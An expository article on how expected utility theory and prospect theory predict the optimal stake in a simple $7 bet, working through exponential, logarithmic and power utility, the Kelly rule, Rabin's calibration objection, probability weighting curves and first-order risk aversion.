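# Prospect theory and expected utility theory on how much to bet: probability weighting, exponential utility and the optimal stake

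## A bet with two outcomes and two ways to value it

Expected utility theory and prospect theory are two accounts of how people value gambles. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person, and it need not rise in proportion to money. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, values gains and losses instead of total wealth and uses decision weights instead of probabilities.

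Expected utility theory has long been used in two ways. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, separates its normative use, as a standard for what a sensible person ought to choose, from its descriptive use, as an account of what people do choose. The theory could succeed in one use and fail in the other. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offer prospect theory only as a description, not as advice. Researchers have mostly compared the two theories on choices between fixed gambles, but either one can also be used to work out how much of a sum of money a person will bet.

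### The $7 bet

Suppose someone has a $7 bonus and can stake any amount s, from $0 to $7, on an outcome with probability p. She ends with 7 + o·s dollars if the bet wins and 7 − s dollars if it loses, where the net odds, o, are her profit per dollar staked on a winning bet. At even money (o = 1), a $3 stake leaves her with $10 or $4. At net odds of 2, the same stake leaves her with $13 or $4.

Writing the chance of winning, p, as log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), is often useful. A probability of 1/2 has log odds of zero, 3/4 about 1.10, and 1/4 about −1.10. If the bettor can bet at even money on either side of a question, changing sides only flips the sign of her log odds.

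The oldest way to value such a bet is by its expected payoff. Moscati traces the idea to Christiaan Huygens, who in 1657 considered a man hiding three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and priced the right to pick a hand at five shillings. For the bonus, the expected payoff is 7 + s·[p·o − (1 − p)], which at even money comes to 7 + s·(2p − 1). This is linear in s, so the best stake is always everything or nothing. With p = 0.51 she should risk the whole $7 for an expected profit of 14 cents. With p = 0.49 she should stake nothing, or the whole $7 on the other side if she can. To explain why anyone stakes $2 or $3, a theory must make the bet's value a nonlinear function of s.

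### Bending the line with utility

Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English version of a Latin paper of 1738, treated utility as a nonlinear function of money. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal chances. Bernoulli thought the poor man should sell it for 9,000 ducats and a rich man should buy it at that price, so the ticket is not worth the same to everyone. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility logarithmic in wealth.

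For any utility function u, the expected utility of the $7 bet is

EU(s) = p·u(7 + o·s) + (1 − p)·u(7 − s).

The certainty equivalent turns this number back into dollars. It is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. If she has $7 and stakes $3 at even money on a fair coin, she ends with $10 or $4. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is the square root of 10 × 4, or about $6.32, so the bet leaves her 68 cents worse off than keeping the $7. Bernoulli did the same calculation for a player who stakes 50 of his 100 ducats on a fair game, and found that the gamble makes his fortune worth less than 87 ducats. For a player who owns 200 ducats, the same bet is equivalent to losing only a little over six. Bernoulli concluded that nobody should stake any part of a fortune on a fair game, and that a man who risks all of it "acts like a simpleton" whatever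 the prize.

Risk aversion is the curvature of u, or how quickly the utility of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. Most work on bets like this one uses exponential or power utility. Exponential utility is u(x) = (1 − e^(−θx))/θ, where θ is risk aversion per dollar and does not change with wealth. Power utility is u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is relative risk aversion and ρ = 1 stands for the logarithm. For the $3 coin bet, exponential utility with θ = 0.1 gives a certainty equivalent of $6.56, and power utility with ρ = 2 gives $5.71. The risk in a given dollar bet lowers its value by the same amount for rich and poor under exponential utility, but by less as wealth grows under power utility, as it did for Bernoulli's two gamblers.

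All these figures treat the $7 as everything she owns. If she has another $10,000 in the bank and her logarithmic utility applies to the total, the coin bet costs her less than a twentieth of a cent, and she is nearly back to staking all or nothing. Bernoulli acknowledged that the expected-payoff rule stays approximately valid "in games of insignificant moment". When the stakes are a few dollars, the results therefore depend heavily on what the x in u(x) includes.

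### Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Allais

Economists took up Bernoulli's idea only in the 1870s, and by the early 1940s few of them still defended it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in 1944 by starting from preferences instead of feelings about money. If a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The most important condition in later versions of their system is independence, which requires that any part two gambles share not affect which one she prefers. Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to events without known probabilities. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, dates its dominance in economics from the early 1950s to the 1990s, though Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic.

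The best-known objection came almost at once, from Allais (1953) in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, which described two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais held that very prudent people would take the certain sum in the first and the larger prize in the second, and no utility function allows both. He meant this as an argument about how a rational person may choose. According to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, decision theorists did not generally treat it as evidence about how people actually choose until the late 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an earlier experiment, conducted in 1974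 by Paul Slovic and Tversky, in which 17 of 29 subjects chose as Allais expected.

### The money managers and the Dow-Jones

Tversky and Kahneman built a version of the problem without stated probabilities. They gave two choices to 156 money managers at a workshop. The payoffs depended on d, the difference between the Dow-Jones index's closing values that day and the next.

| | d below 30 | d from 30 to 35 | d above 35 | Share choosing it |
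|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem I: f | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Problem I: g | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem II: f′ | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem II: g′ | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Let b be a manager's own probability for the middle band and c the probability for the top band. In Problem I, the first column is the same for f and g and cancels. An expected-utility maximizer prefers f exactly when

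(b + c)·u(25,000) > b·u(0) + c·u(75,000).

In Problem II the first column cancels again, which leaves the same inequality as the condition for preferring f′ to g′. So anyone who picks f must also pick f′, whatever she believes about the index and whatever the shape of her utility function. Yet 53% of the managers picked f and g′.

Careless answers alone would not easily produce this pattern, because slips that were equally likely in both problems would yield the two reversals equally often. The shares in the table imply that only about 8% of the managers made the opposite reversal, choosing g and f′. Tversky and Kahneman ran the same design with 98 Stanford students, using the point spread of an upcoming football game and paying a random tenth of them according to one of their choices. Of these students, 46% showed the same pattern and about 16% showed the reverse.

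The two problems differ only in the payoff when d is below 30, which is $25,000 in Problem I and nothing in Problem II. Moving from f to g therefore removes the middle band from a payment that was certain, while moving from f′ to g′ removes it from a payment that was already uncertain. If people value gambles linearly in probability, removing a given amount of probability has the same effect whatever the starting probability, but it mattered more to most of these managers when the payment had been certain.

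### Reference points, losses and decision weights

Prospect theory first departs from expected utility theory in how it values outcomes. In the theory, people value changes from a reference point, the position they count as neutral, and a value function v replaces the utility function u. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less the farther the outcome is from that point. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, and the median answer was $202.

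The second departure is in how probabilities are weighted. People judge probabilities relative to impossibility and certainty, so a change matters most near 0 or 1. Raising a chance of winning from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, has more effect than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. The curve of decision weights against probability is therefore shaped like a backwards S, steep at both ends and flat in the middle. It lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for large ones. The students' certainty equivalents for a chance of winning $100 follow this shape. The median was $14 for a 5% chance, $36 for a 50% chance and $78 for a 95% chance.

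How the weights enter the $7 bet depends on what she takes as her reference point. In a gains frame she regards the whole bonus as winnings, so that $10 and $4 are both gains, one larger than the other. The weight on each gain is the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing strictly better. For the better outcome this is w(p), since nothing is better still. For the worse outcome it is w(1) − w(p), which equals 1 − w(p), because she is certain to end with at least that much. The value of the bet is

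V(s) = w(p)·v(7 + o·s) + [1 − w(p)]·v(7 − s).

The two weights sum to one by construction. If w(0.75) = 0.6, the remaining 25% chance of ending with $4 gets a weight of 0.4. The formula is the same as expected utility, with w(p) in place of p.

The same rule can account for the Dow-Jones choices. Preferring f to g and g′ to f′ requires 1 − w(1 − b) > w(b + c) − w(c), so removing the middle band from certainty must reduce the weight more than removing it from b + c. A curve that is steep near 1 and flat in the middle can satisfy this inequality, but a straight line cannot.

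In a mixed frame, the $7 already in hand is the reference point. Winning is then a gain of o·s and losing is a loss of s:

V(s) = w⁺(p)·v(o·s) + w⁻(1 − p)·v(−s).

Here she values the upside as a chance of o·s and otherwise nothing, and separately values the downside as a chance of −s and otherwise nothing. The weights within each half sum to one, but the weight on "nothing" drops out because nothing has a value of zero. The two remaining weights come from separate curves, and their sum can be more or less than one. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that all 25 students gave an even chance a weight below one half for both gains and losses, so their two weights for a coin toss summed to less than one.

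### What changed between 1979 and 1992

The rule of subtracting one weight from another belongs to the 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky had transformed each outcome's probability separately, which can overvalue a gamble with many outcomes. Suppose a gamble offers ten prizes from $6.90 to $6.99, each with a 10% chance, that a 10% chance has a weight of 0.15, and that value is proportional to money. The weights then total 1.5, and the gamble is valued at $10.42, well above a sure $7 that beats every prize in it. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble at least as likely to reach every level of payoff cannot be the worse one. The original theory needed an extra step in which people notice dominated options and discard them. The 1992 version instead weights the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, an idea that Tversky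 and Kahneman took from John Quiggin and David Schmeidler. The ten weights then sum to one, which removes the problem. However, people do sometimes choose dominated gambles when the dominance is hard to see, and the newer version cannot explain that.

The revision changes little for the $7 bet. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the 1979 theory already used the weights w(p) and 1 − w(p) for a gamble between two gains, and that the two versions agree on every two-outcome gamble if gains and losses share one weighting curve. Later experiments have contradicted both versions, and Birnbaum (2018) concludes that neither accurately describes choice. Expected utility remains the main model in finance and game theory, which Moscati attributes partly to its simplicity and partly to the lack of an agreed successor.

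The choice of frame makes a much larger difference. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. To accept $30 more of possible loss, they wanted $62 more of possible gain. In another problem every amount was $70 higher, so all the outcomes were gains, and the students wanted only $29 more on the larger gain to accept $30 less on the smaller one. A person who has just received a $7 bonus could see a failed $3 bet as $3 lost or as $4 won. Tversky and Kahneman had rules of thumb for how people frame their choices but acknowledged that they had no formal theory of it, so anyone using their equations has to supply the frame.

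## Expected utility: the stake follows from belief and risk aversion

In expected utility theory, the bettor's probability p and her utility function u determine one best stake for any bet, without the need to specify a frame. Her beliefs about the event affect the stake only through p, and her attitude to risk affects it only through u. This separation is the theory's main attraction as a description of behavior. If she bets more on this week's game than on last week's at the same odds, the difference must come from her opinion of the teams, because her utility function is the same in both weeks. An economist who has inferred that function from a few bets can then predict her stake in all the others.

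### From the utility function to the stake

The stake is right when risking one more dollar would add exactly as much expected utility as it takes away. With probability p, the extra dollar brings in o dollars when she already has 7 + o·s. With probability 1 − p, it costs her a dollar when she has only 7 − s. If u′ stands for marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar, the condition is

p·o·u′(7 + o·s) = (1 − p)·u′(7 − s).

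Under exponential utility, marginal utility is e^(−θx), so the condition becomes

p·o·e^(−7θ)·e^(−θ·o·s) = (1 − p)·e^(−7θ)·e^(θ·s).

The factor e^(−7θ) is the only place where her $7 appears, and it cancels. Collecting the remaining exponentials on one side gives p·o/(1 − p) = e^(θ(1 + o)s), and taking logarithms gives the stake:

s* = [ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln o] / [θ(1 + o)].

At even money ln o is zero and 1 + o is 2, so the stake is her log odds divided by twice her risk aversion:

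s* = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2θ).

This is a maximum because marginal utility falls as she gets richer. As her stake grows, each extra dollar she could win matters less to her and each extra dollar she could lose matters more. If the formula gives more than $7, she stakes the $7. If it gives a negative number, she stakes nothing, or bets on the other side if she can.

*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) derives the same result for a prediction-market trader who buys contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. The number she buys is the log odds of her belief minus the log odds of the price, all divided by θ. A bet at net odds o is equivalent to buying these contracts at 1/(1 + o) dollars each, and the log odds of that price are −ln o. The numerator of the stake formula therefore measures how far her belief is from the odds on offer. At net odds of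 2, a contract costs 33 cents, and she bets whenever she thinks the event is more than 33% likely.

### The $7 bet in numbers

Calculating the stake in dollars requires a value for θ. The $7 bet comes from a betting experiment with football fans that Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) ran for *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*. They set θ by the probability at which a person first stakes everything, using p = 0.9 as an illustration. Then 7 = ln 9/(2θ), so θ is about 0.157 per dollar. The same person stakes $1.29 at p = 0.6, $2.70 at 0.7 and $4.42 at 0.8. At p = 0.51 she stakes 13 cents, whereas the expected-payoff rule would have her stake the whole $7.

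She still bets at 0.51, and she would at 0.501. A very small bet carries almost no risk, so only its expected profit matters, and at even money that is positive on one side or the other unless p is exactly 1/2. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1971 that anyone with a smooth utility function, not just an exponential one, wants at least a small part of any favorable bet. The no-bet range, the set of probabilities at which she bets on neither side, is therefore the single point p = 1/2. It widens if she can stake only whole dollars, as in the experiment. A $1 bet is then better than none only if her log odds exceed θ, so she doesn't bet when p is between about 0.46 and 0.54.

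Her stake does not depend on her other money. At p = 0.6 she stakes $1.29 whether the $7 is all she has or she has another $10,000 in the bank. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) notes that only exponential utility has constant risk aversion per dollar, so no other utility function has this property.

The stake rises faster and faster as p approaches 1. Its slope is 1/[2θ·p(1 − p)], or about 13 cents per percentage point near p = 0.5 and 35 cents near p = 0.9. The second derivative is (2p − 1)/[2θ·p²(1 − p)²], so the curve is convex (bending upward) above 1/2 and, if a bet on the other side counts as a negative stake, concave below it.

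A different θ stretches or shrinks the curve without changing its shape. Someone who first stakes the full $7 at p = 0.7 has a θ of about 0.061 and stakes $3.35 at p = 0.6. As long as neither stake reaches $7, every bettor with exponential utility stakes 3.4 times as much on an 80% chance as on a 60% chance, whatever her risk aversion. The formula can also be used to infer a bettor's belief from her stake. If θ is 0.157, a $3 even-money stake implies a belief of about 72%.

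Better odds can raise or lower the optimal stake. With θ = 0.157, moving from even money to net odds of 2 raises the stake from $1.29 to $2.33 at p = 0.6, but lowers it from $7 to $6.14 at p = 0.9. At the better odds, she wins over $12 if the $6.14 bet succeeds, and further winnings would add little to her utility.

### The mean-variance shortcut

Gabbay and colleagues do most of their analysis with a simpler formula, which values a bet at its expected profit minus a penalty proportional to its variance. An even-money bet of s dollars has a variance of 4p(1 − p)s². Under exponential utility the penalty for a small bet is θ/2 times the variance, so the value of the bet is roughly

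(2p − 1)·s − 2θ·p(1 − p)·s²,

and the best stake is (2p − 1)/[4θ·p(1 − p)].

With θ = 0.157, the shortcut gives a stake of $1.33 at p = 0.6, four cents above the exact stake. It gives $3.03 at 0.7, $5.97 at 0.8 and $14.16 at 0.9. The last figure is twice the exact stake, which is already everything she has. As Gabbay and colleagues point out, the shortcut works for small bets. For large ones it understates the harm from a loss, which grows exponentially with the loss under exponential utility, while the variance penalty grows only with its square.

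In practice they choose the risk aversion so that the shortcut gives a stake of $7 at a chosen probability. If that probability is 0.9, the shortcut's stakes at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are $0.66, $1.50 and $2.95, between half and two-thirds of the exact ones. Either way, the curve bends more under the shortcut than under exponential utility.

### Logarithmic and power utility give other shapes

Gabbay and colleagues derive the convex relation between probability and stake from exponential utility, though they call it "quite general". With logarithmic utility and no money besides the $7, the best even-money stake s satisfies p/(7 + s) = (1 − p)/(7 − s). This gives s = 7·(2p − 1), which is linear in p.

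Gamblers know this as the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. At even money, the rule is to stake the fraction 2p − 1 of one's money. At other odds the fraction is p − (1 − p)/o, which follows from the same maximization that *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) sets up for a contract at any price. Kelly derived the rule from long-run growth rather than utility. He asked how a gambler who makes a long series of bets and reinvests her winnings can make her money grow fastest. At p = 0.6 the Kelly fraction is 20%, and her money grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If she stakes 40% each time, her money slowly shrinks, even though every bet is in her favor.

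In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) recount Paul Samuelson's objection that the Kelly rule cannot be right for everybody, because no single strategy can maximize every utility function. The objection is hard to answer for a single $7 bet, because the rule's advantage in growth depends on a long run of bets. For a single bet, the rule only describes what a person with logarithmic utility would do.

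Power utility covers a whole range of attitudes. Its marginal utility is x^(−ρ), so at even money the best stake satisfies

(7 + s)/(7 − s) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/ρ),

which gives s = 7·tanh(log odds/(2ρ)). The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows, so the stake never quite reaches $7 unless she is certain. With ρ = 1 the formula reduces to the Kelly fraction. The table compares the stakes for someone who has only the $7.

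| p | Exponential, θ = 0.157 | Logarithmic (ρ = 1) | Power, ρ = 2 | Power, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1.29 | $1.40 | $0.71 | $2.69 |
| 0.7 | $2.70 | $2.80 | $1.46 | $4.83 |
| 0.8 | $4.42 | $4.20 | $2.33 | $6.18 |
| 0.9 | $7.00 | $5.60 | $3.50 | $6.83 |

With ρ = 2 the steps get larger as p rises, and with ρ = 0.5 they get smaller. More generally, the curvature of the staked fraction f as a function of p has the same sign as (2p − 1) − f/ρ. Above p = 1/2 this is positive when ρ exceeds 1 and negative when ρ is below 1. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (2019) works out a similar family for races with many horses. At one extreme the gambler puts all her money on one horse, which maximizes her best possible payoff. At the other she spreads her bets so that she ends with the same sum whichever horse wins, which maximizes her worst possible payoff. Kelly's rule and maximizing expected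 return lie in between.

Expected utility theory alone allows stakes that accelerate with p, rise linearly or level off, so accelerating stakes are not in themselves evidence of probability weighting.

These results also depend on her other money, which did not matter under exponential utility. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, wanted to explain why players in a coin-betting experiment often staked far more than the Kelly fraction. For one last bet with g dollars of game money and w dollars outside the game, logarithmic utility gives a stake of (2p − 1)(1 + w/g) of the game money. At p = 0.6, a person with the $7 bonus should stake all of it if she has at least $28 elsewhere. Logarithmic utility matches the person who first stakes everything at p = 0.9 only if she has just $1.75 besides the bonus.

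The alternative is to assume she is extremely risk averse. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* shows that, for small bets, power utility acts like exponential utility with θ equal to ρ divided by wealth. A person with $10,000 and a θ of 0.157 would need a ρ of about 1,570, compared with 1 for Bernoulli's logarithmic utility.

### Rabin's objection

The economist Matthew Rabin developed such numbers into a general argument against using the utility of wealth to explain caution over small sums. A version of it applies to the $7 bet. If $7 is exactly the best stake at p = 0.9, then 0.9·u′(14) must equal 0.1·u′(0), whatever the shape of u. An extra dollar is therefore worth one-ninth as much to her if she ends the bet with $14 as it is if she ends with nothing. If u measures the utility of lifetime wealth, the value of an extra dollar to her falls by eight-ninths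 when her lifetime wealth rises by $14.

With exponential utility, she turns down an even chance of losing L or winning G whenever e^(θL) + e^(−θG) is more than 2. The second term is always positive, so once e^(θL) reaches 2, no prize is large enough. With θ = 0.157, this happens at L = ln 2/θ, which is $4.42. She would stake $4.42 at even money on an 80% chance, but she would not risk it on a coin flip for a billion dollars. She would not stake the whole $7 for any prize unless her chance of winning were above two-thirds. Her utility function has a ceiling at 1/θ, and a gain of $7 already takes her two-thirds of the way there.

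Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, credits an earlier example of this kind to Bengt Hansson, and shows that the problem arises with any concave utility function, not just the exponential. Suppose a person with such a function turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. On average, then, she values each of the next 11 dollars at no more than 10/11 of each of the last 10. Since marginal utility never rises, the dollar at W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 of the dollar at W − 10, where W is her wealth. If she would also refuse the bet when $21 richer, the dollar at W + 32 is worth at most 10/11 of that, or about 5/6 of the dollar at W − 10. Repeating the step every $21 lowers the bound to about 1% of the dollar at W − 10 within $1,000, and Rabin's own bound is lower still.

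Someone who refuses the $10 bet at every level of wealth must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum at all. Refusing to risk $1,000 for $1,050 similarly rules out risking $20,000 for any prize. A refusal that holds only below some level of wealth also has extreme consequences. If she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has less than $100,000, then at $90,000 she also turns down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion.

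Repeated bets lead to the same problem. Samuelson had a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. He proved that under expected utility theory, a person who would refuse such a bet at every level of wealth in a wide enough range should also refuse a hundred of them. With θ = 0.157, the $7 bettor refuses an even chance of losing $4 or winning $8, which to her is as bad as losing 49 cents for sure. Under exponential utility the certainty equivalents of independent bets add up, so a hundred of these flips are as bad to her as losing about $49 for sure, even though they have an expected profit of $200 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

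Rabin concluded that expected utility theory is "manifestly not close to the right explanation" of caution over modest stakes, and proposed loss aversion instead. However, Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments count against a broad class of rival theories.

### Utility of income instead of wealth

The main reply is that Rabin's argument assumes u is a function of total wealth, which expected utility theory does not require. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, point out that the axioms, including independence, concern preferences among gambles over prizes, and that these prizes could be amounts of final wealth or amounts of income from the bet. Economists who model auctions usually assume income. Rabin's argument relies on the person refusing the bet at successively higher levels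 of wealth, so it does not apply if utility depends only on the income from each bet.

Cox and Sadiraj construct concave utility functions for income under which a person turns down a coin flip that would win her $110 or lose her $100, but accepts attractive large gambles. In one version, she has an uncertain outside income averaging $10,000 and accepts a coin flip that could lose her $20,000 if the prize is at least $44,000.

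The reply answers the general theorem, but it does not defend exponential utility with θ = 0.157. That curve implies refusing to risk $4.42 for a billion dollars. This is a single choice at a single level of wealth, so the implication holds even if u is the utility of income. Cox and Sadiraj's own examples are not exponential. The best defense is to treat the exponential curve as an approximation for outcomes between $0 and $14, the only ones possible in the even-money bet, and to assume that the true curve flattens more slowly above $14. The stakes in the table then remain valid, but one can no longer use θ to predict choices about large prizes.

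This reply also has serious drawbacks. If utility depends only on income, the amount a person invests in a risky asset never depends on her wealth, which Cox and Sadiraj themselves call implausible. (They add that prospect theory has the same defect, and suggest letting utility depend on income and initial wealth separately.) Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) observe in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* that utility of income is the same thing as reference dependence. It amounts to prospect theory without the decision weights. Anyone who defends expected utility theory this way accepts half of prospect theory, along with its problem of deciding what the reference point is. Cox and Sadiraj count a guaranteed sum as part of initial wealth, so the $7 bonus would be wealth, and the income from the bet would be a gain of o·s or a loss of s. With exponential utility this leaves the stake unchanged,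 but logarithmic utility is undefined for negative income.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the two readings on 77 students in Rotterdam, of whom 88% refused an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11. The students' measured utility was linear over such sums, so curvature could not explain the refusals. The students were then given the same choice described in two ways. In the first, they would receive €11 and could accept a gamble with a roughly even chance of losing €10 or winning €11. In the second, they would receive €1 and could choose between a sure €10 and a gamble with a roughly even chance of €21 or nothing. The final amounts are identical, so anyone who cares only about final wealth would choose the same way both times. But 78% refused the gamble in the first description and 62% in the second.

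The difference supports reference dependence, though it is modest for a sample of this size. Loss aversion also cannot fully explain caution, because people are cautious even when they cannot lose money. Cox and Sadiraj cite an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 81% of 175 people chose the safer of two such lotteries when the riskier one had the higher average payoff. Expected utility theory can explain this caution only with a curved utility function, while prospect theory can also explain it by the weight people give to the chance of the better prize.

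## Prospect theory when every outcome is a gain

In a gains frame, loss aversion does not affect the $7 bet, and prospect theory differs from expected utility theory only in using the decision weight w(p) instead of p. The effect on the stake depends on the shape of the weighting curve, so calculating it requires a formula for that curve.

### Formulas for the weighting curve

Tversky and Kahneman used

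w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

With γ = 1 the weight equals p, and lower values bend the curve into an inverse S. The median estimate of γ for their students was 0.61 for gains. The formula is simple, but its one parameter changes both how bent the curve is and how high it lies. It also fails if γ is very low, because a higher probability can then get a lower weight. With γ = 0.2, for example, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.075 and a 50% chance only 0.054. Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026), in *Betting Under Common Beliefs*, cite a finding by Rieger and Wang that the curve is an inverse S only for γ between 0.279 and 1.

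Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different curve from axioms about preferences:

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α].

Prelec's one-parameter weighting function crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, for any α between 0 and 1, and changes there from concave to convex. Prelec chose this shape to fit earlier estimates, which put the crossing at about one-third. A two-parameter version, exp[−β·(−ln p)^α], allows the crossing point to vary. Raising β lowers the whole curve, while α still controls the bend.

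The most convenient formula for working out stakes is

w(p) = b·p^γ / [b·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

Dividing w by 1 − w gives b·(p/(1 − p))^γ, so the log odds of the weight are a linear function of the log odds of the probability, with intercept ln b and slope γ. According to Stott's *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Karmarkar proposed the line without an intercept in the late 1970s, and Goldstein and Einhorn added the intercept in 1987, though they did not at first use it to transform probabilities. The slope γ, called sensitivity, measures how strongly the weights respond to probability. The elevation b determines the weight of an even chance, which is b/(1 + b) for any γ.

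For example, a 90% chance of winning means odds of 9 to 1. If b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, raising 9 to the power 0.6 gives 3.74, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 2.62. The weight is then 2.62/3.62, or about 0.72. The table shows these weights beside those from the one-parameter formulas.

| Probability | Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | Prelec, α = 0.6 | Log-odds form, b = 0.7, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.043 |
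| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.412 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.772 | 0.723 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.939 | 0.917 |

The three curves are so similar that they are hard to tell apart using choice data. Stott fitted 256 versions of prospect theory to people's choices between 90 pairs of gambles. The best version used Prelec's one-parameter curve, but which curve did best depended on the value function and the model of random error used with it.

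All three are steep at the ends and flatter in the middle. In the log-odds form, raising a chance from 0 to 10% adds 0.158 to its weight, raising it from 40% to 50% adds 0.057, and raising it from 90% to certainty adds 0.277. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) extends the idea to events without stated probabilities. An event has more impact when it turns the impossible into the possible, or the possible into the certain.

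The formulas are least reliable for probabilities near 0 and 1. Rablen (2023), in *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, points out that each formula's slope at p = 0 is infinite when its exponent is below 1 and zero when the exponent is above 1. Both extremes do appear in insurance experiments, where some people pay far too much to avoid a rare loss and others pay nothing. However, the same person may do either at different times, and Tversky and Kahneman claim accuracy for their own formula only between 5% and 95%.

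### From weights to the stake

The condition for the best stake is the one from expected utility theory with w(p) in place of p. With exponential utility it becomes

w(p)·o·e^(−θ·o·s) = [1 − w(p)]·e^(θ·s),

after the $7 cancels as before. Taking logarithms and substituting the log-odds form gives

s* = [ln b + γ·ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln o] / [θ(1 + o)].

Setting b = 1 and γ = 1 gives the unweighted stake. The sensitivity parameter γ multiplies the bettor's log odds of winning, so with γ = 0.6 she responds to them only 60% as strongly as an expected-utility maximizer does. The elevation parameter b adds a constant, ln b. With b = 0.7 this constant is −0.357, which has the same effect as cutting the net odds on offer by 30%.

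She responds in full to the odds, which are amounts of money, so the sensitivity γ does not multiply ln o. At even money ln o is zero, and if b = 1 as well, γ only shrinks every stake in the same proportion, exactly as a higher θ would.

### The no-bet range

At even money she backs a team only if ln b + γ·ln(p/(1 − p)) is positive, which requires log odds above −ln b/γ. With b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, this threshold is 0.594, or a probability of 0.644. By the same calculation, she backs the other team only if the first team's chance is below 0.356. She bets on neither team between 0.356 and 0.644, whereas under expected utility theory she abstains only at p = 1/2.

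Decision weights take the place of beliefs in the formula, but they are not beliefs. Suppose a bettor gives her team a 60% chance of winning. If she backs it, winning gets a weight of 0.472 and losing gets 0.528, so even a small bet looks bad. Someone who believed the team's chance was 47.2% would back its opponent. But if the bettor considers backing the opponent, its 40% chance of winning gets a weight of only 0.354, and that bet looks even worse. The two weights on winning add up to 0.826, rather than 1 as beliefs would, because pessimism lowers the weight on winning whichever team she backs.

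Risk aversion does not affect the width of the range, since θ does not appear in the condition. The range comes from pessimism (b below 1), not from the inverse S. With b = 1, an even chance gets a weight of exactly one-half, and the range has zero width for any γ. With b = 0.7 and full sensitivity, it runs from 0.412 to 0.588. Low sensitivity widens it, because her log odds must rise further to offset the same pessimism. The other two formulas also give an even chance a weight below one-half, so they produce a range too. It runs from about 0.354 to 0.646 for the Tversky–Kahneman curve in the table and from 0.419 to 0.581 for the Prelec curve.

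### First-order risk aversion

An even-money bet at p = 0.64 has an expected profit of 28 cents per dollar staked, yet she refuses to stake even a penny on it. Arrow's result implies that no smooth utility function can account for this refusal.

Segal and Spivak (1990) named the two cases in *First order versus second order risk aversion*. The risk premium is the sure amount a person would give up to avoid a gamble with an expected profit of zero. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, define risk aversion as first-order if this premium is proportional to the size of the gamble when the gamble is small. With smooth expected utility, the premium for a small gamble is proportional to the square of its size, so risk aversion is second-order.

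For a small even-money bet on a fair coin, the weighted premium is about (1 − 2w(½))·s, or 17.6 cents per dollar staked. Her premium on a 10-cent bet is about 1.8 cents. For the expected-utility bettor with θ = 0.157, the premium on the same bet is less than a tenth of a cent.

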